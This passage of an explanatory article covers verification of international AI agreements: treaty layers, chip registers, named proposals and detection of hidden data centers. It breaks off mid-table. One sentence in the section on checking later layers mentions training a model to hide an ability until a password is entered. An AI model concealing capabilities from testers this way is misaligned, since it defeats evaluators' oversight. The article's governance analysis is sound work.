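# International rules on AI at each stage: training, fine-tuning, inference and AI-enabled devices

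## The four layers and why checking them differs

Under international rules on artificial intelligence (AI), states would promise one another to limit what they and the companies on their territory do with AI. Such an agreement has to name the activity it limits, and there are four broad candidates, or layers: training a model, changing it afterwards, running it in a data center, and putting it on a device such as a drone. Checking that a state keeps its promise generally gets harder in that order, because the activity needs less hardware, happens in more places and involves more secrets. The order has exceptions, since running models can take as many chips as training them, but it holds well enough to explain why most proposals begin with training.

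### One model, from data center to drone

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Software combines an input, such as a question or an image, with the weights through a long series of multiplications and additions to produce an output. Whoever has the file can run the model and change it. But the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, describes current techniques for understanding the inner workings of the most capable models as inadequate for reliably proving anything about them to another party. Inspectors would therefore have little way to check compliance with a treaty that banned "dangerous weights", and proposals apply to activities and equipment instead.

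Arithmetic on this scale requires specialised processors called AI chips, and large data centers hold thousands of them. "Compute" means either this hardware or the amount of calculation it performs, which is measured in FLOPs. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers.

Take a made-up model with a trillion weights, and chips that each manage 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, about 40% of what a leading chip of 2022 reaches on paper. (Newer chips are faster, which shrinks the chip counts below.)

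In training, the first layer, a company starts from random weights, feeds in text, and adjusts the weights a little after each batch so that the model predicts the text better. By a common rule of thumb, the whole calculation, called a training run, takes six operations per weight for every token, or fragment of a word, in the text. With a trillion weights and about 17 trillion tokens, that comes to 10²⁶ FLOP, or 2.9 million chip-days, which is 29,000 chips working for a hundred days. One company does this with specialist staff in one very large data center or a few linked ones. The chips and their cooling might draw 40 megawatts, about as much as a town.

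Fine-tuning is further training that changes an existing model. The developer does it to make the model follow instructions or refuse certain requests, and a customer may do it to make the model better at chemistry. If the model is open-weight, meaning the developer has published its weights, anyone who downloads them can fine-tune it and remove the refusals. A change that used a thousandth of the original compute would take 10²³ FLOP, or 290 chips for ten days, which a customer could rent in a small part of somebody else's data center. Developers' own later training can use much more compute than this, and many useful changes need far less.

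Inference is running the trained model to get outputs. At one byte per weight, the model takes up a terabyte, so one copy needs about ten chips with 100 gigabytes of memory each. Commercial services run many copies. The 29,000 chips that trained the model could afterwards hold 2,900 copies, answering users in dozens of countries, and the data center's operator may never look at that work. A satellite photograph of the building does not show whether the chips are being used for training or inference.

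The last layer is the AI-enabled device, a mobile machine that runs a model on its own hardware, such as a drone. A drone cannot carry ten data center chips, so engineers would train a smaller model, perhaps on outputs of the large one, with a few billion weights that fit on a single small processor. A manufacturer or an army workshop then copies the model file onto the drone's board. After that, the model needs no data center or network connection. Each drone is a separate site to check, and a technician with a cable can replace its model.

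### Prover and Verifier

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, defines verification as any process by which member states can assess each other's compliance with an agreement. The state that tries to show its compliance is called the Prover, and the state that examines the evidence is called the Verifier. In a treaty between rivals, each state would usually be both at once.

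Verification matters even before a treaty exists because it determines which treaties states can have. Two governments may both prefer mutual restraint to a race, yet race anyway because neither can tell whether the other is holding back. Harack and colleagues point to the late Cold War, when new ways of verifying missiles expanded the realistic options for arms control and eventually made the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty possible.

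Unilateral verification is checking that needs no permission from the state being checked. Satellites can photograph a data center under construction, and intelligence services can track chip purchases or recruit someone on the staff. For the made-up model, these methods would probably reveal the building and its power supply, but probably not whether the chips inside are being used to train a forbidden model or to answer an online shop's customers. Harack and colleagues find unilateral methods useful for tracking a state's broad activity, such as its investment in compute and electricity, but of limited use for checking rules about particular computations.

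Those rules need cooperative verification, in which the Prover actively helps by admitting inspectors, handing over records or letting the Verifier attach instruments to its machines. The weakness is that the Prover can then influence what the Verifier sees. Much of the technical work on AI treaties aims to make cooperative evidence hard to fake, with unilateral intelligence as a cross-check on whether the Prover has shown everything.

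### Why proposals start from chips

Training a model takes data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, so they can be copied at almost no cost without removing the original. The same is true of the finished weights, since a terabyte fits on a pocket-sized drive. No inspector could certify that a state does not possess a certain file. Compute comes from chips, which are physical objects. Each chip is in one place and has a manufacturer and a seller, and a state that gives it up no longer has it.

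The UN Scientific Advisory Board gives five reasons for building verification on compute. Advanced AI requires it, and the compute used to train the most capable models has doubled roughly every six months for a decade. Large installations are detectable. Suppliers can withhold chips from a buyer, which nobody can do with ideas. Inspectors can measure quantities of compute. Finally, supply is concentrated, with one company, TSMC, making about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

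Some of these reasons are weaker than others. The supply chain is concentrated now, but it may not stay that way. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was ordering few of the American chips it may still buy while it tried to build its own, though he thought China was many years behind (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). If China catches up sooner than he expects, a treaty that relies on one chokepoint in the supply chain will become less effective.

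Excludability also creates a political problem. The United States already uses it against China through export controls, and the same article describes new restrictions of November 16 that cover overseas data centers where Chinese firms rent computing power. The Chinese government will doubt that a chip register is neutral if the government sponsoring it is also withholding chips from China.

Larger training operations are easier to detect, but Harack and colleagues deliberately avoid relying on size. They assume that developers will be able to split a large training run across many distant sites with little loss of efficiency. In the example, ten buildings with 2,900 chips each would then do the work of one large building, and checks would have to reach small data centers as well as giant ones. They also assume that better algorithms may produce far more capable models with the same compute.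 The largest runs keep growing, which makes them easier to see, but any fixed level of capability takes less and less compute to reach, so a limit set at a fixed number of FLOP would catch fewer and fewer of the models it was meant to cover.

The strongest argument for starting a treaty with chips is that AI depends on hardware. However algorithms change, a model has to run on some hardware, and AI chips do the job much better than other processors. But covering chips alone would not be enough, because a full inventory of a state's chips would not show what they were computing.

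### Secrets, and proving a negative

Information that proves compliance can also expose secrets or weaknesses. Harack and colleagues call this transparency-security tradeoff the central political challenge for some of the agreements they study. It can arise even with basic facts. A Verifier would first ask for a list of data centers with their chip counts, but a hostile air force could use the same list to choose targets. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers the tradeoff most acute in such cases, where a location or a total reveals something of strategic value.

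The secrets that need protecting also differ by layer. In training, they are mostly the developer's methods, data and model weights. In inference, they include whatever users typed, and some of those users may be intelligence analysts. In a weapon, they include the software, which an inspector would need to read but which could help an enemy defeat the weapon.

The other obstacle is that a state that has promised to stay below a limit has to show that nobody on its territory ran anything larger. It can be fairly easy for a company to show how it trained a model, because it can produce the training transcript, which records the data, the settings and successive saved versions of the weights. But no number of accurate transcripts can rule out a hidden run that broke the limit, so confirming the state's claim requires complete coverage of the runs on its territory.

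Counting hardware helps here because it replaces an open-ended search for a secret project with the task of accounting for a known number of chips. If a Verifier knows how many chips a state has and can account for how nearly all of them were used, too little chip-time remains for a secret run. To see how close to all of them the Verifier must get, suppose the country in the example owns a million chips, which gives it 365 million chip-days a year.

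| Activity | Chip-days | Share of the country's yearly total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The training run | 2.9 million | 0.8% |
| The fine-tuning run | 2,900 | 0.0008% |
| One copy of the model running all year | 3,650 | 0.001% |
| The small model on board a drone | 0 | 0% |

A Verifier who could account for 99.5% of the chip-time could rule out a full-size hidden training run. That standard is demanding, but auditors work to similar ones. The unexplained 0.5% would still be enough for about 630 fine-tuning runs, or for running 500 copies of a forbidden model all year. The drones do not appear in the accounts at all, because they carry their own processors. All of this assumes that the total of a million chips is right. Any chips the state never declared are missing from the accounts, so someone has to look for them separately.

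The two obstacles make each other worse. Complete coverage means accounting for every chip, including those belonging to the intelligence services, which a state least wants to discuss. A Prover who exempts them leaves an unknown number of chips unaccounted for. Engineers hope to get around this with cryptographic commitments and confidential computing. Cryptographic commitments are short strings that fix what some data was without revealing it. Confidential computing uses chip features that keep data hidden during a calculation and attest which code ran. The UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that today's confidential computing would withstand every state-level attacker.

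Experts disagree about how soon such tools could support a treaty. Harack and colleagues think that states could verify rules on data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort, but they expect much less for weapons. The UN Board collected estimates for verification built into hardware, which range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. That wide range is probably a better guide to what is known than the more hopeful view. The Board's brief is not an independent check on that view, because Harack, Trager and two of their co-authors took part in the expert roundtable behind it.

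### The diplomatic position at the end of 2026

No binding treaty both limits AI at any of the four layers and entitles states to check one another's compliance. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI, with a round due in November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, they also agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to Bessent in The Straits Times. That would be a rule about the use of AI in war, where compliance is hardest to check. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found it in no written statement from the talks, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge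 of military AI*. The White House accord of September 29 is a voluntary, domestic document, which Trump signed with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It records only what the signers "believe" each company "should" do about controls and audits, according to a former US official who negotiated binding security agreements with companies, writing in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The companies have since accepted some dates, including December 31, 2026 for hiring an external auditor, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported on December 3. Wider agreement looks distant. Washington planned to press the other G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies, Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, while the British Prime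 Minister, Andy Burnham, wants the same group to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety in November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

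## Deciding which layers an agreement should bind

A layer that inspectors can check easily is worth binding only if a rule there achieves what the parties want. No single layer serves all four goals that governments might have for an AI treaty: early warning that a rival is about to gain a new capability, a cap on how capable AI becomes, protection against misuse, and a human in control of every weapon.

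### Matching purposes to layers

Rules meant to give governments early warning work best at the training stage. The made-up model took a hundred days to train, so a government that learned of the run on its first day would have about three months to prepare before anyone could use the result. Such rules can let training go ahead, as long as they require developers to declare their runs and include some way to catch those who don't. But models can gain capabilities without another large training run. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives the example of reasoning models, which can gain abilities by doing more calculation on each question during inference. Fine-tuning can also add skills. A register of large training runs would miss both kinds of gain.

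A treaty that caps capability has to cover fine-tuning as well as initial training, and perhaps inference too. If it limited only initial training, a developer could stop just under the limit, call the model finished, and then continue training it. The treaty also has to give someone the authority to lower the limit as algorithms improve.

Misuse depends on who is using the model and why. A hospital's security team might ask a model to find a weakness in the hospital's software and write code that breaks in through it, so that the team can test its defences. A criminal planning to extort money from the hospital might send the same request. Harack and colleagues use this contrast between defenders ("white hats") and attackers ("black hats") to show the limits of training rules. Because the model receives identical text in both cases, no rule about its creation can make it help one person and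 refuse the other. A company that runs the model in a data center can at least find out who its customer is. Harack and colleagues say future models might handle such distinctions by themselves, but they call this speculative.

A training rule could be effective against the misuse of capabilities that have very few legitimate users. Hardly anyone needs a commercial chatbot that can help design a biological weapon, so a treaty could forbid developers to create one. Breaking into software is a harder case because the people who defend it need the same skill.

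Whether a human controls a weapon depends on how engineers build the weapon and how soldiers use it. The same image-recognition model can mark a possible tank on a screen and wait for an operator, or trigger the missile directly. The difference may be a few lines of software outside the model. A limit on training would not change that software, so an agreement meant to keep weapons under human control needs a rule on the device or on military procedure.

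Harack and colleagues conclude from cases like these that rules early in the chain can shape the whole industry that comes after them, and even governments' expectations about relative power, but are "too blunt to solve every governance problem". Training rules can still help, because a strict rule at one layer can make the later ones much easier to police. If a treaty prevents a dangerous model from being built, nobody has to watch for people running it. If developers guard a model's weights so well that nobody can copy them, few organisations can fine-tune it and inspectors have fewer places to visit.

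Harack and colleagues are less certain about some of their other examples. Strict control over training data might produce models safe enough for anyone to download, but they doubt whether even a capable team could do this with current methods.

Checks at later layers can also reveal violations at earlier ones. If a treaty forbids training on certain data, testers can examine the finished model for abilities it could have learned only from that data. These tests can miss violations, though, because a developer can train a model to hide an ability until someone enters a password.

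### What states could verify, and when

Harack and colleagues rate several kinds of agreement twice, once for a treaty that states implement today and once for one that follows five years of serious preparation. Rules on data center computation, which cover training, fine-tuning and ordinary inference, go from "no" to "yes". Rules on AI-enabled weapons go from "very limited" to "limited", and a joint system for detecting and responding to emergencies in computing goes from "no" to "maybe". Pooling resources for a shared international project gets a "yes" both times, because states have long experience of running joint institutions.

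These ratings are approximate judgments by Harack and colleagues, and nobody has yet run a regime that could test them. Taken literally, they put weapons ahead of data centers today, but that probably reflects an imprecise scale more than any real advantage. The standard is also demanding, because Harack and colleagues assume that intelligence agencies and armed forces will use AI for secret work and that a treaty may have to cover even that work in detail. A treaty that exempted military computing would be easier to verify, but a rival would gain much less from it.

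Other writers are more optimistic about the present. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that states could already verify a joint slowdown with simple methods. Inspectors would work alongside staff in laboratories and data centers, question them, and examine the hardware by hand. The article argues that this would make an unapproved training run about as hard to hide as a plane taking off from a controlled runway. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) also argues that states can constrain development and deployment in ways that outsiders can audit.

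The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Harack and colleagues answer "no" on the assumption that states will refuse to give an inspector that much freedom. With it, she probably would notice a very large run at a known site, but she would also learn a great deal about the laboratory's methods and its government customers. Whether a slowdown is verifiable today therefore depends largely on how much the parties will let inspectors see.

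The choice of layers also depends on the kind of rule. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists several things states could verify now or soon: the amount of compute, its division between training and inference, the location of hardware, the source of training data, and whether developers carried out safety evaluations. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on verification methods, warns against basing a treaty on aggregate compute figures, because a model's total FLOP or the share of chips doing inference reveals little about whether a state is secretly developing or running something forbidden. This objection applies most strongly to rules against misuse, which depend on what the chips are computing. For early warning, a reliable total would give the other side most of the information it wanted.

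An agreement's purpose also determines how much a Verifier can safely miss. Harack and colleagues consider a perfect monitoring system that covers only 80% of a state's hardware, and they leave open whether the remaining 20% matters. For the hypothetical country with a million chips, 20% comes to 73 million chip-days a year, enough for 25 training runs of the example's size. A cap on capability would then be nearly useless. A rule about how commercial services screen their customers might still work fairly well, since most customers would still be screened.

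The acceptable delay varies in the same way. A state can use a cryptographic commitment to fix a record of its computations now, then let the Verifier examine the details months later, when the secrets are less valuable. Harack and colleagues expect Provers to prefer longer delays than Verifiers do. Rules against misuse can tolerate some delay if punishment still deters. But Daley points out that if a regime finds a prohibited run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, the finding is informative but too late to serve as a warning.

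Negotiators have before now left the activity that was hardest to verify out of a treaty. In early 1963, as Daley recounts, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt to accept. The treaty they signed that year excluded underground tests, which both countries continued for decades. An AI treaty that bound only training might have a similar result, with developers putting more of their effort into fine-tuning and inference.

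### Two tests from the history of arms control

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines why states have managed to limit some weapons but not others. It compares 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves in modern times, almost all of which also have civilian uses. The comparison rests on two properties: distinguishability, which is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use, and integration, which is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors need to look more closely when military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, but close inspection reveals more about unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used.

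Long-range missiles are easy to recognise and have few uses, which makes them easier to limit by agreement. Nuclear technology is harder to classify as civilian or military, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But it is isolated from the rest of the economy and the army, so states could accept intrusive inspections. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets about nuclear technology, but they raised no security fears beyond the nuclear program. Ships are widely used, but battleships are recognisable by their guns and armour, and the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 relied on intelligence services without any inspections.

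Vaynman and Volpe place technologies that fail both tests in a "dead zone", where detecting a violation requires access so close that it exposes too much. They put drones, cyber weapons and space systems there, and expect AI to join them because its military and civilian uses will look alike and both will be widespread.

That verdict applies to AI as a single technology. It changes somewhat if one considers each layer separately and asks how well inspectors could tell forbidden from permitted activity, whether or not the rule separates military from civilian uses.

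Training does poorly on the first test because nobody outside the building can tell a forbidden run from a permitted one. Its result on the second depends on what else the building is used for. Daley places large-scale compute uneasily between missile silos and biotechnology, because the same cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs. If training had a site to itself, inspectors would learn little beyond the training, and its position would be closer to that of nuclear power. If the site also handles other work, training falls into the dead zone with the rest.

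A treaty could change this by requiring separation. Harack and colleagues sketch one version for two rivals who think that developing AI, rather than running it, shifts power between them. Both would do all major development in large data centers at known locations and run military models in data centers built into shipping containers, which each side could move and hide. A state that broke the agreement would put its development sites at risk of attack, but a surprise attack could not easily destroy either side's capacity to run models in a war. They describe the container idea as highly speculative, but it shows that the choice of layers can affect the incentive to strike first as well as the ease of inspection.

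Fine-tuning does worse than training on both tests. Customers throughout the economy do it, and teaching a model chemistry for a drug company closely resembles doing so for a weapons program. Rules about the purpose of inference are even deeper in the dead zone, as the hospital example shows. Rules about which models a data center may run would need less information, so they should be somewhat easier. Drones are in the dead zone even without a model, and violations are harder to detect when a technician can swap the model file.

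Vaynman and Volpe hold other factors equal and do not claim that technology decides the outcome. Sixteen of their 24 technologies are in the same group as warships, which leaves eight for the other three groups. The evidence that agreements fail in the dead zone therefore comes from a handful of cases. It is a good reason to expect trouble with rules on inference and weapons, but it does not prove that such rules are impossible.

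As an alternative, they suggest managing behavior instead of capability, which means observing the effects of what states do and no longer trying to control what they possess. They acknowledge that a response can then come only after the damage. That may be tolerable for a cyberattack on a bank, but it would be useless for a cap meant to prevent an irreversible disaster. The approach also fits poorly with requirements for human control of weapons, because the wreckage of a target does not show whether a person approved the strike.

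### Three designs compared

Three recent proposals, none of them adopted by any government, make different choices about what to bind.

| Design | What it binds | What it leaves free | Aim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Training above set limits, and research toward superintelligence | Current AI applications | Stop before superintelligence |
| Plan A | Nearly all AI chips, and the capability of models that companies train and run on them | Commercial use below a rising ceiling | Slow progress down and share it |
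| Daley's reference case | Large training runs, which developers must declare and open to monitoring | Any level of capability, once declared | Prevent surprise |

The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at nearly every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would limit the scale of training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), track AI chips, and verify how their owners use them. People could keep using today's AI applications.

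The case for this design depends on how one sees the danger. If superintelligence would probably be catastrophic, and nobody knows how much more training would produce it, then it makes sense to stop well below the estimated amount. The drafters believe their proposal would be technically sufficient if states implemented it today, but they warn that advances in capabilities or methods could weaken it.

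That is why the agreement also prohibits research that leads toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. A new way of training a powerful model on a few ordinary computers, for instance, would undermine every measure that depends on counting chips. But research needs less hardware than any other part of AI, so enforcing a ban on it means monitoring people and ideas, which chip-based proposals were trying to avoid. A halt would also require the leading country to give up its lead, and everyone to forgo any benefits the next generation of models might have brought.

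The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published its Plan A in July 2026. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends the plan through a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text but speaks only for himself, explains how the plan would work in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centers that each side may audit. Existing companies keep training and selling models there. Both countries keep AI capability under the same ceiling and raise it together, until they pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the most gifted humans. They then spend roughly a decade using those models to work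 on making more powerful AI safe.

Alexander's main reason for raising the ceiling is that agreements break down. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in 2026. If a pause collapsed before achieving anything, everyone would be back where they started. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, and once a university's computers can train a dangerous model, no inspection system will find every project.

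Hidden chips also limit the time available. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a state using the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. In the hypothetical country with a million chips, 1.5% is 15,000 chips, which could repeat the example's whole training run in a little over six months. Plan A therefore depends on the forecast that large secret runs, even over many years, would not produce a decisive advantage, rather than on preventing every such run. That forecast is much harder to check than a chip inventory.

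MIRI and the AI Futures Project disagree most sharply about research. MIRI would ban dangerous research, while the AI Futures Project's Plan A would require developers to publish their research. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* acknowledges the appeal of everyone learning which practices are frightening and then stopping them. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A never settles what counts as too dangerous. Under the plan, once a training practice becomes known, governments bargain and threaten, and the practice is banned everywhere if enough countries, weighted by influence, oppose it. On that reading, Plan A provides information but lets the stronger countries decide what to ban. The objection seems right, though a treaty written today could hardly list the dangerous practices of 2035. Other critics see chip tracking as a step toward a surveillance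 state, a claim that Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* rejects.

Daley's reference case, which he uses to study verification rather than as a finished treaty, would require much less. The United States and China would each require developers to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute. They would prohibit such runs unless they were monitored, but would not otherwise restrict what developers could build. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep tamper-evident records. A jointly governed secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and could request access if it found discrepancies.

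Declaring training runs can benefit two competitors even while they go on competing. If each side knows what the other is training, neither has to prepare constantly for the worst. Daley argues that this fails if the leading country believes a large enough lead will become permanent, because warning its rival would then only give up part of that advantage, and it has no reason to join. Verification cannot create a shared interest where none exists. A declaration also does not reduce dangers from the model itself, and the government that receives it may respond by training a bigger model.

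Daley's version is probably the first to try for someone mainly worried about surprise, because it requires states to reveal the least. Someone who expects superintelligence to be catastrophic would get little from it and would need something like the other two. None of the three is designed around human control of weapons. Plan A's audited data centers might help limit misuse, but only if the parties added rules about customers and purposes.

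### Starting at home

Domestic rules can come before an international agreement. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, proposes domestic rules that other countries could later adopt. One would make American companies spend at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research whose results they publish, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Auditors would check how a company divided its compute, without having to judge how dangerous any model was.

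Companies could still get around this, for example by having a customer generate training data and send it back, so the proposal also bans buying such data and training on customers' data. The AI Futures Project also expects fixed shares to provide most of their extra time early on, when models are less capable, although it thinks extra time would be more valuable later.

Another option would let companies use AI for AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. This would restrict inference, and auditors would need to see what the model was doing. The group's preferred option limits risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government might set the maximum at 1% a month. This would come closest to the agreement's purpose, and it would reward companies for choosing safer methods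 as well as for slowing down. But it would depend on subjective estimates that companies would lobby to lower and a hostile government could abuse. Shares of compute are a cruder measure, but two rivals could more easily agree on what the numbers were.

The group argues that domestic limits would also slow China, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy and fewer methods to steal. That seems plausible while the United States leads, but the effect would be smaller if Chinese developers came to rely mainly on their own work.

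### The case against a treaty of this kind

Some critics think the whole approach borrows too much from arms control. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues that the two governments should not treat their dialogue as a negotiation over mutual limits on AI models. It disagrees with Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants agreements that constrain Chinese development and modestly limit American capabilities. It also cites the industry analyst Paul Triolo, who expects no arms control from the dialogue but thinks it could lead to a mechanism for managing crises.

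Others doubt that the danger is great enough to justify a strict cap, and evidence about verification cannot settle that dispute. Semafor reported that supporters of faster AI development dismissed Plan A because they reject the premise that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. If they are right about the danger, a strict cap would delay medical and economic gains with very little safety benefit. Kokotajlo replied that people can enjoy the growth only if they avoid the risks that come with it.

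Daley adds an objection that would remain even if everyone agreed about the danger. A state that fears spying restricts what inspectors see, which leaves doubt about compliance. Opponents at home use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better monitoring tools may make this worse, because software that can detect a forbidden run can also infer other secrets from the same records. Daley proposes designing and testing channels that reveal compliance and as little else as possible, though he considers it conjecture that any channel could do this against a determined state.

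The AI Frontiers article predicts that politics will change faster than the critics assume. If AI causes mass unemployment or makes weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain, it argues, the political will for a slowdown could appear quickly, and China would have strong incentives to accept if the United States slowed down first and offered mutual audits. This is a guess about how governments behave under pressure. The critics' objections are most serious for MIRI's halt and Plan A's ceiling, which require each side to rely on the other's restraint for its security. They are less serious for a duty to declare large training runs, which is much closer to the crisis mechanism that Triolo has in mind.

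## Accounting for chips and finding undeclared data centers

Even the mildest of these designs, a duty to declare large training runs, requires an inventory of chips. Chips missing from the inventory could be used to train, fine-tune or run a model that the treaty forbids, so a gap weakens the rules at all three data center layers. Closing the gap requires keeping accurate records of chips and searching for any that the records omit.

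### Building a chip register

The parties must first agree on what counts as an AI chip. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, borrow the test in American export controls, which considers a chip's total performance, its performance for its size, and whether the maker markets it for data centers. Any such definition gives chipmakers a reason to design chips that fall just outside it. Nvidia designed the H800 and H20 around the export rules, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. American officials have already had to revise their criteria, and the parties to a treaty would need a quick way to amend theirs. The definition would exclude most consumer graphics cards, at least at first.

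Because some chips are much faster than others, the register also needs a common unit. Epoch AI, a research group that compiles data on the industry, uses the H100-equivalent, named after an Nvidia data center chip. It divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

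Each state then declares the sites where it already has chips, the number and type at each, and the owners. Nobody has kept a central record of the millions of chips already in use, so *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft, would rely mainly on chip makers' and distributors' sales records for the previous few years. Inspectors could compare these records with the owners' inventories.

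New chips are easier to track because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) points out that inspectors could estimate a factory's maximum output from its floor area and its number of lithography machines, which print the circuits. Each chip would get a unique ID at the factory, and its owner would have to update the register whenever the chip was sold or moved.

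Inspectors would then visit the declared sites and check a random sample of chips, which can reveal that declared chips are missing but can't find undeclared ones. The sample can be small. If 1% of a site's declared chips are missing, an inspector who looks for 300 of them at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing, whether the site declared ten thousand chips or a million.

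Sampling also fails if the inspector cannot tell a real chip from a fake. American prosecutors charged three men in March 2026 over servers diverted to China, alleging that they used substitute servers and transferred identification labels to get through audits, as Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* reports. The inspector should therefore make the sampled chip perform a calculation that a dummy could not, rather than rely on its label. Between visits, tamper-evident cameras could monitor the racks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds a practice from nuclear inspection, comparing a building with its design to check for hidden rooms.

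Finally, inspectors reconcile their count with the number of chips they should find, which is the declared opening stock, plus production and imports, minus exports and scrapped chips. A shortfall means that chips have disappeared or that a record is wrong. Some shortfalls will be innocent, because chip makers book a sale when they deliver the hardware, often to a company that assembles servers, and Epoch AI notes that installation can take weeks or months more. A state could also cheat by reporting working chips as broken and scrapped, so inspectors would want to watch the chips being destroyed.

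### The world stock, and a worked reconciliation

Public estimates of the global stock of AI chips are inferred from company accounts and analysts' figures. In January 2026, Epoch AI put the stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, which need over 10 gigawatts of power, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. *How to Catch a GPU*, a July 2026 survey of verification methods, uses a figure of 20.2 million chips, of which Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to their corporate owners.

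Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google held the most, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. The asset records of these five companies would therefore cover most of the compute in a global register. But the companies often build data centers abroad, and as of early 2026 Epoch AI had not estimated how the world's AI compute is divided by physical location. The owners also don't always know what their chips are being used for, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the compute they use.

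Suppose that treaty records covered 95% of the 20.2 million chips. The remaining 5% is 1.01 million chips. If they perform like those in the made-up example, where the training run took 2.9 million chip-days and one copy of the finished model needed ten chips, the gap looks like this:

| Share of the stock on record | Chips unseen | Time to repeat the training run | Or copies of the model running |
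| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 78% (owner known today) | 4.5 million | 15 hours | 450,000 |
| 95% | 1.01 million | 2.9 days | 101,000 |
| 99% | 202,000 | 14 days | 20,200 |
| 99.5% | 101,000 | 29 days | 10,100 |

This worst case assumes that one state holds every missing chip and can link them all together. In practice many would be broken, in transit or in the hands of small companies with nothing to hide. But the Verifier cannot tell from the accounts whether a million missing chips were lost through bad paperwork or are in a secret program. Even if 99.5% of chips were accounted for, the rest could repeat the run within a month, so the Verifier needs evidence beyond the register to rule out places where the missing chips could be.

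### Why MIRI would track chips before buildings

In their report, written at MIRI, Scher and Thiergart advise against skipping the register and relying only on searches for data centers. MIRI's *Summary* of the report, from March 2026, repeats the advice.

Their main reason is that a dangerous amount of compute can be housed in inconspicuous buildings. A cluster of 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and a state could spread a large training run over many such clusters. The million unseen chips in the table would fill about 200 of them. Hundreds of existing data centers have more than enough power for a cluster of this size. Most data centers also have nothing to do with AI, which accounted for less than a fifth of the industry's power use when Scher and Thiergart wrote. If a treaty covered every medium-sized data center, inspectors would have to examine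 a government's classified networks to confirm that they contained no AI chips.

The chip supply, by contrast, passes through a few factories. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, if the parties can stop new chips from entering unmonitored channels, they need to search for hidden capacity only once, when the agreement begins. That search is the weak point of the advice, because chip tracking works well for chips not yet made but helps much less with the millions sold before tracking began. For those, the Verifier has to rely on old sales records and on looking for the buildings that house them. Scher and Thiergart recommend doing both, but accept that a search for buildings might be enough if only sites with more than 50,000 chips mattered.

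### Ten ways to look

Wasil and colleagues list ten methods of detecting forbidden data centers or training runs and group them by the access each requires. They also give an example of how a state might evade each one.

| Access needed | Method | How a state might evade it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None from the suspected state | Remote sensing, such as satellites | Build underground, or pump the heat into a lake |
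| | Whistleblowers | Keep the project small and secret |
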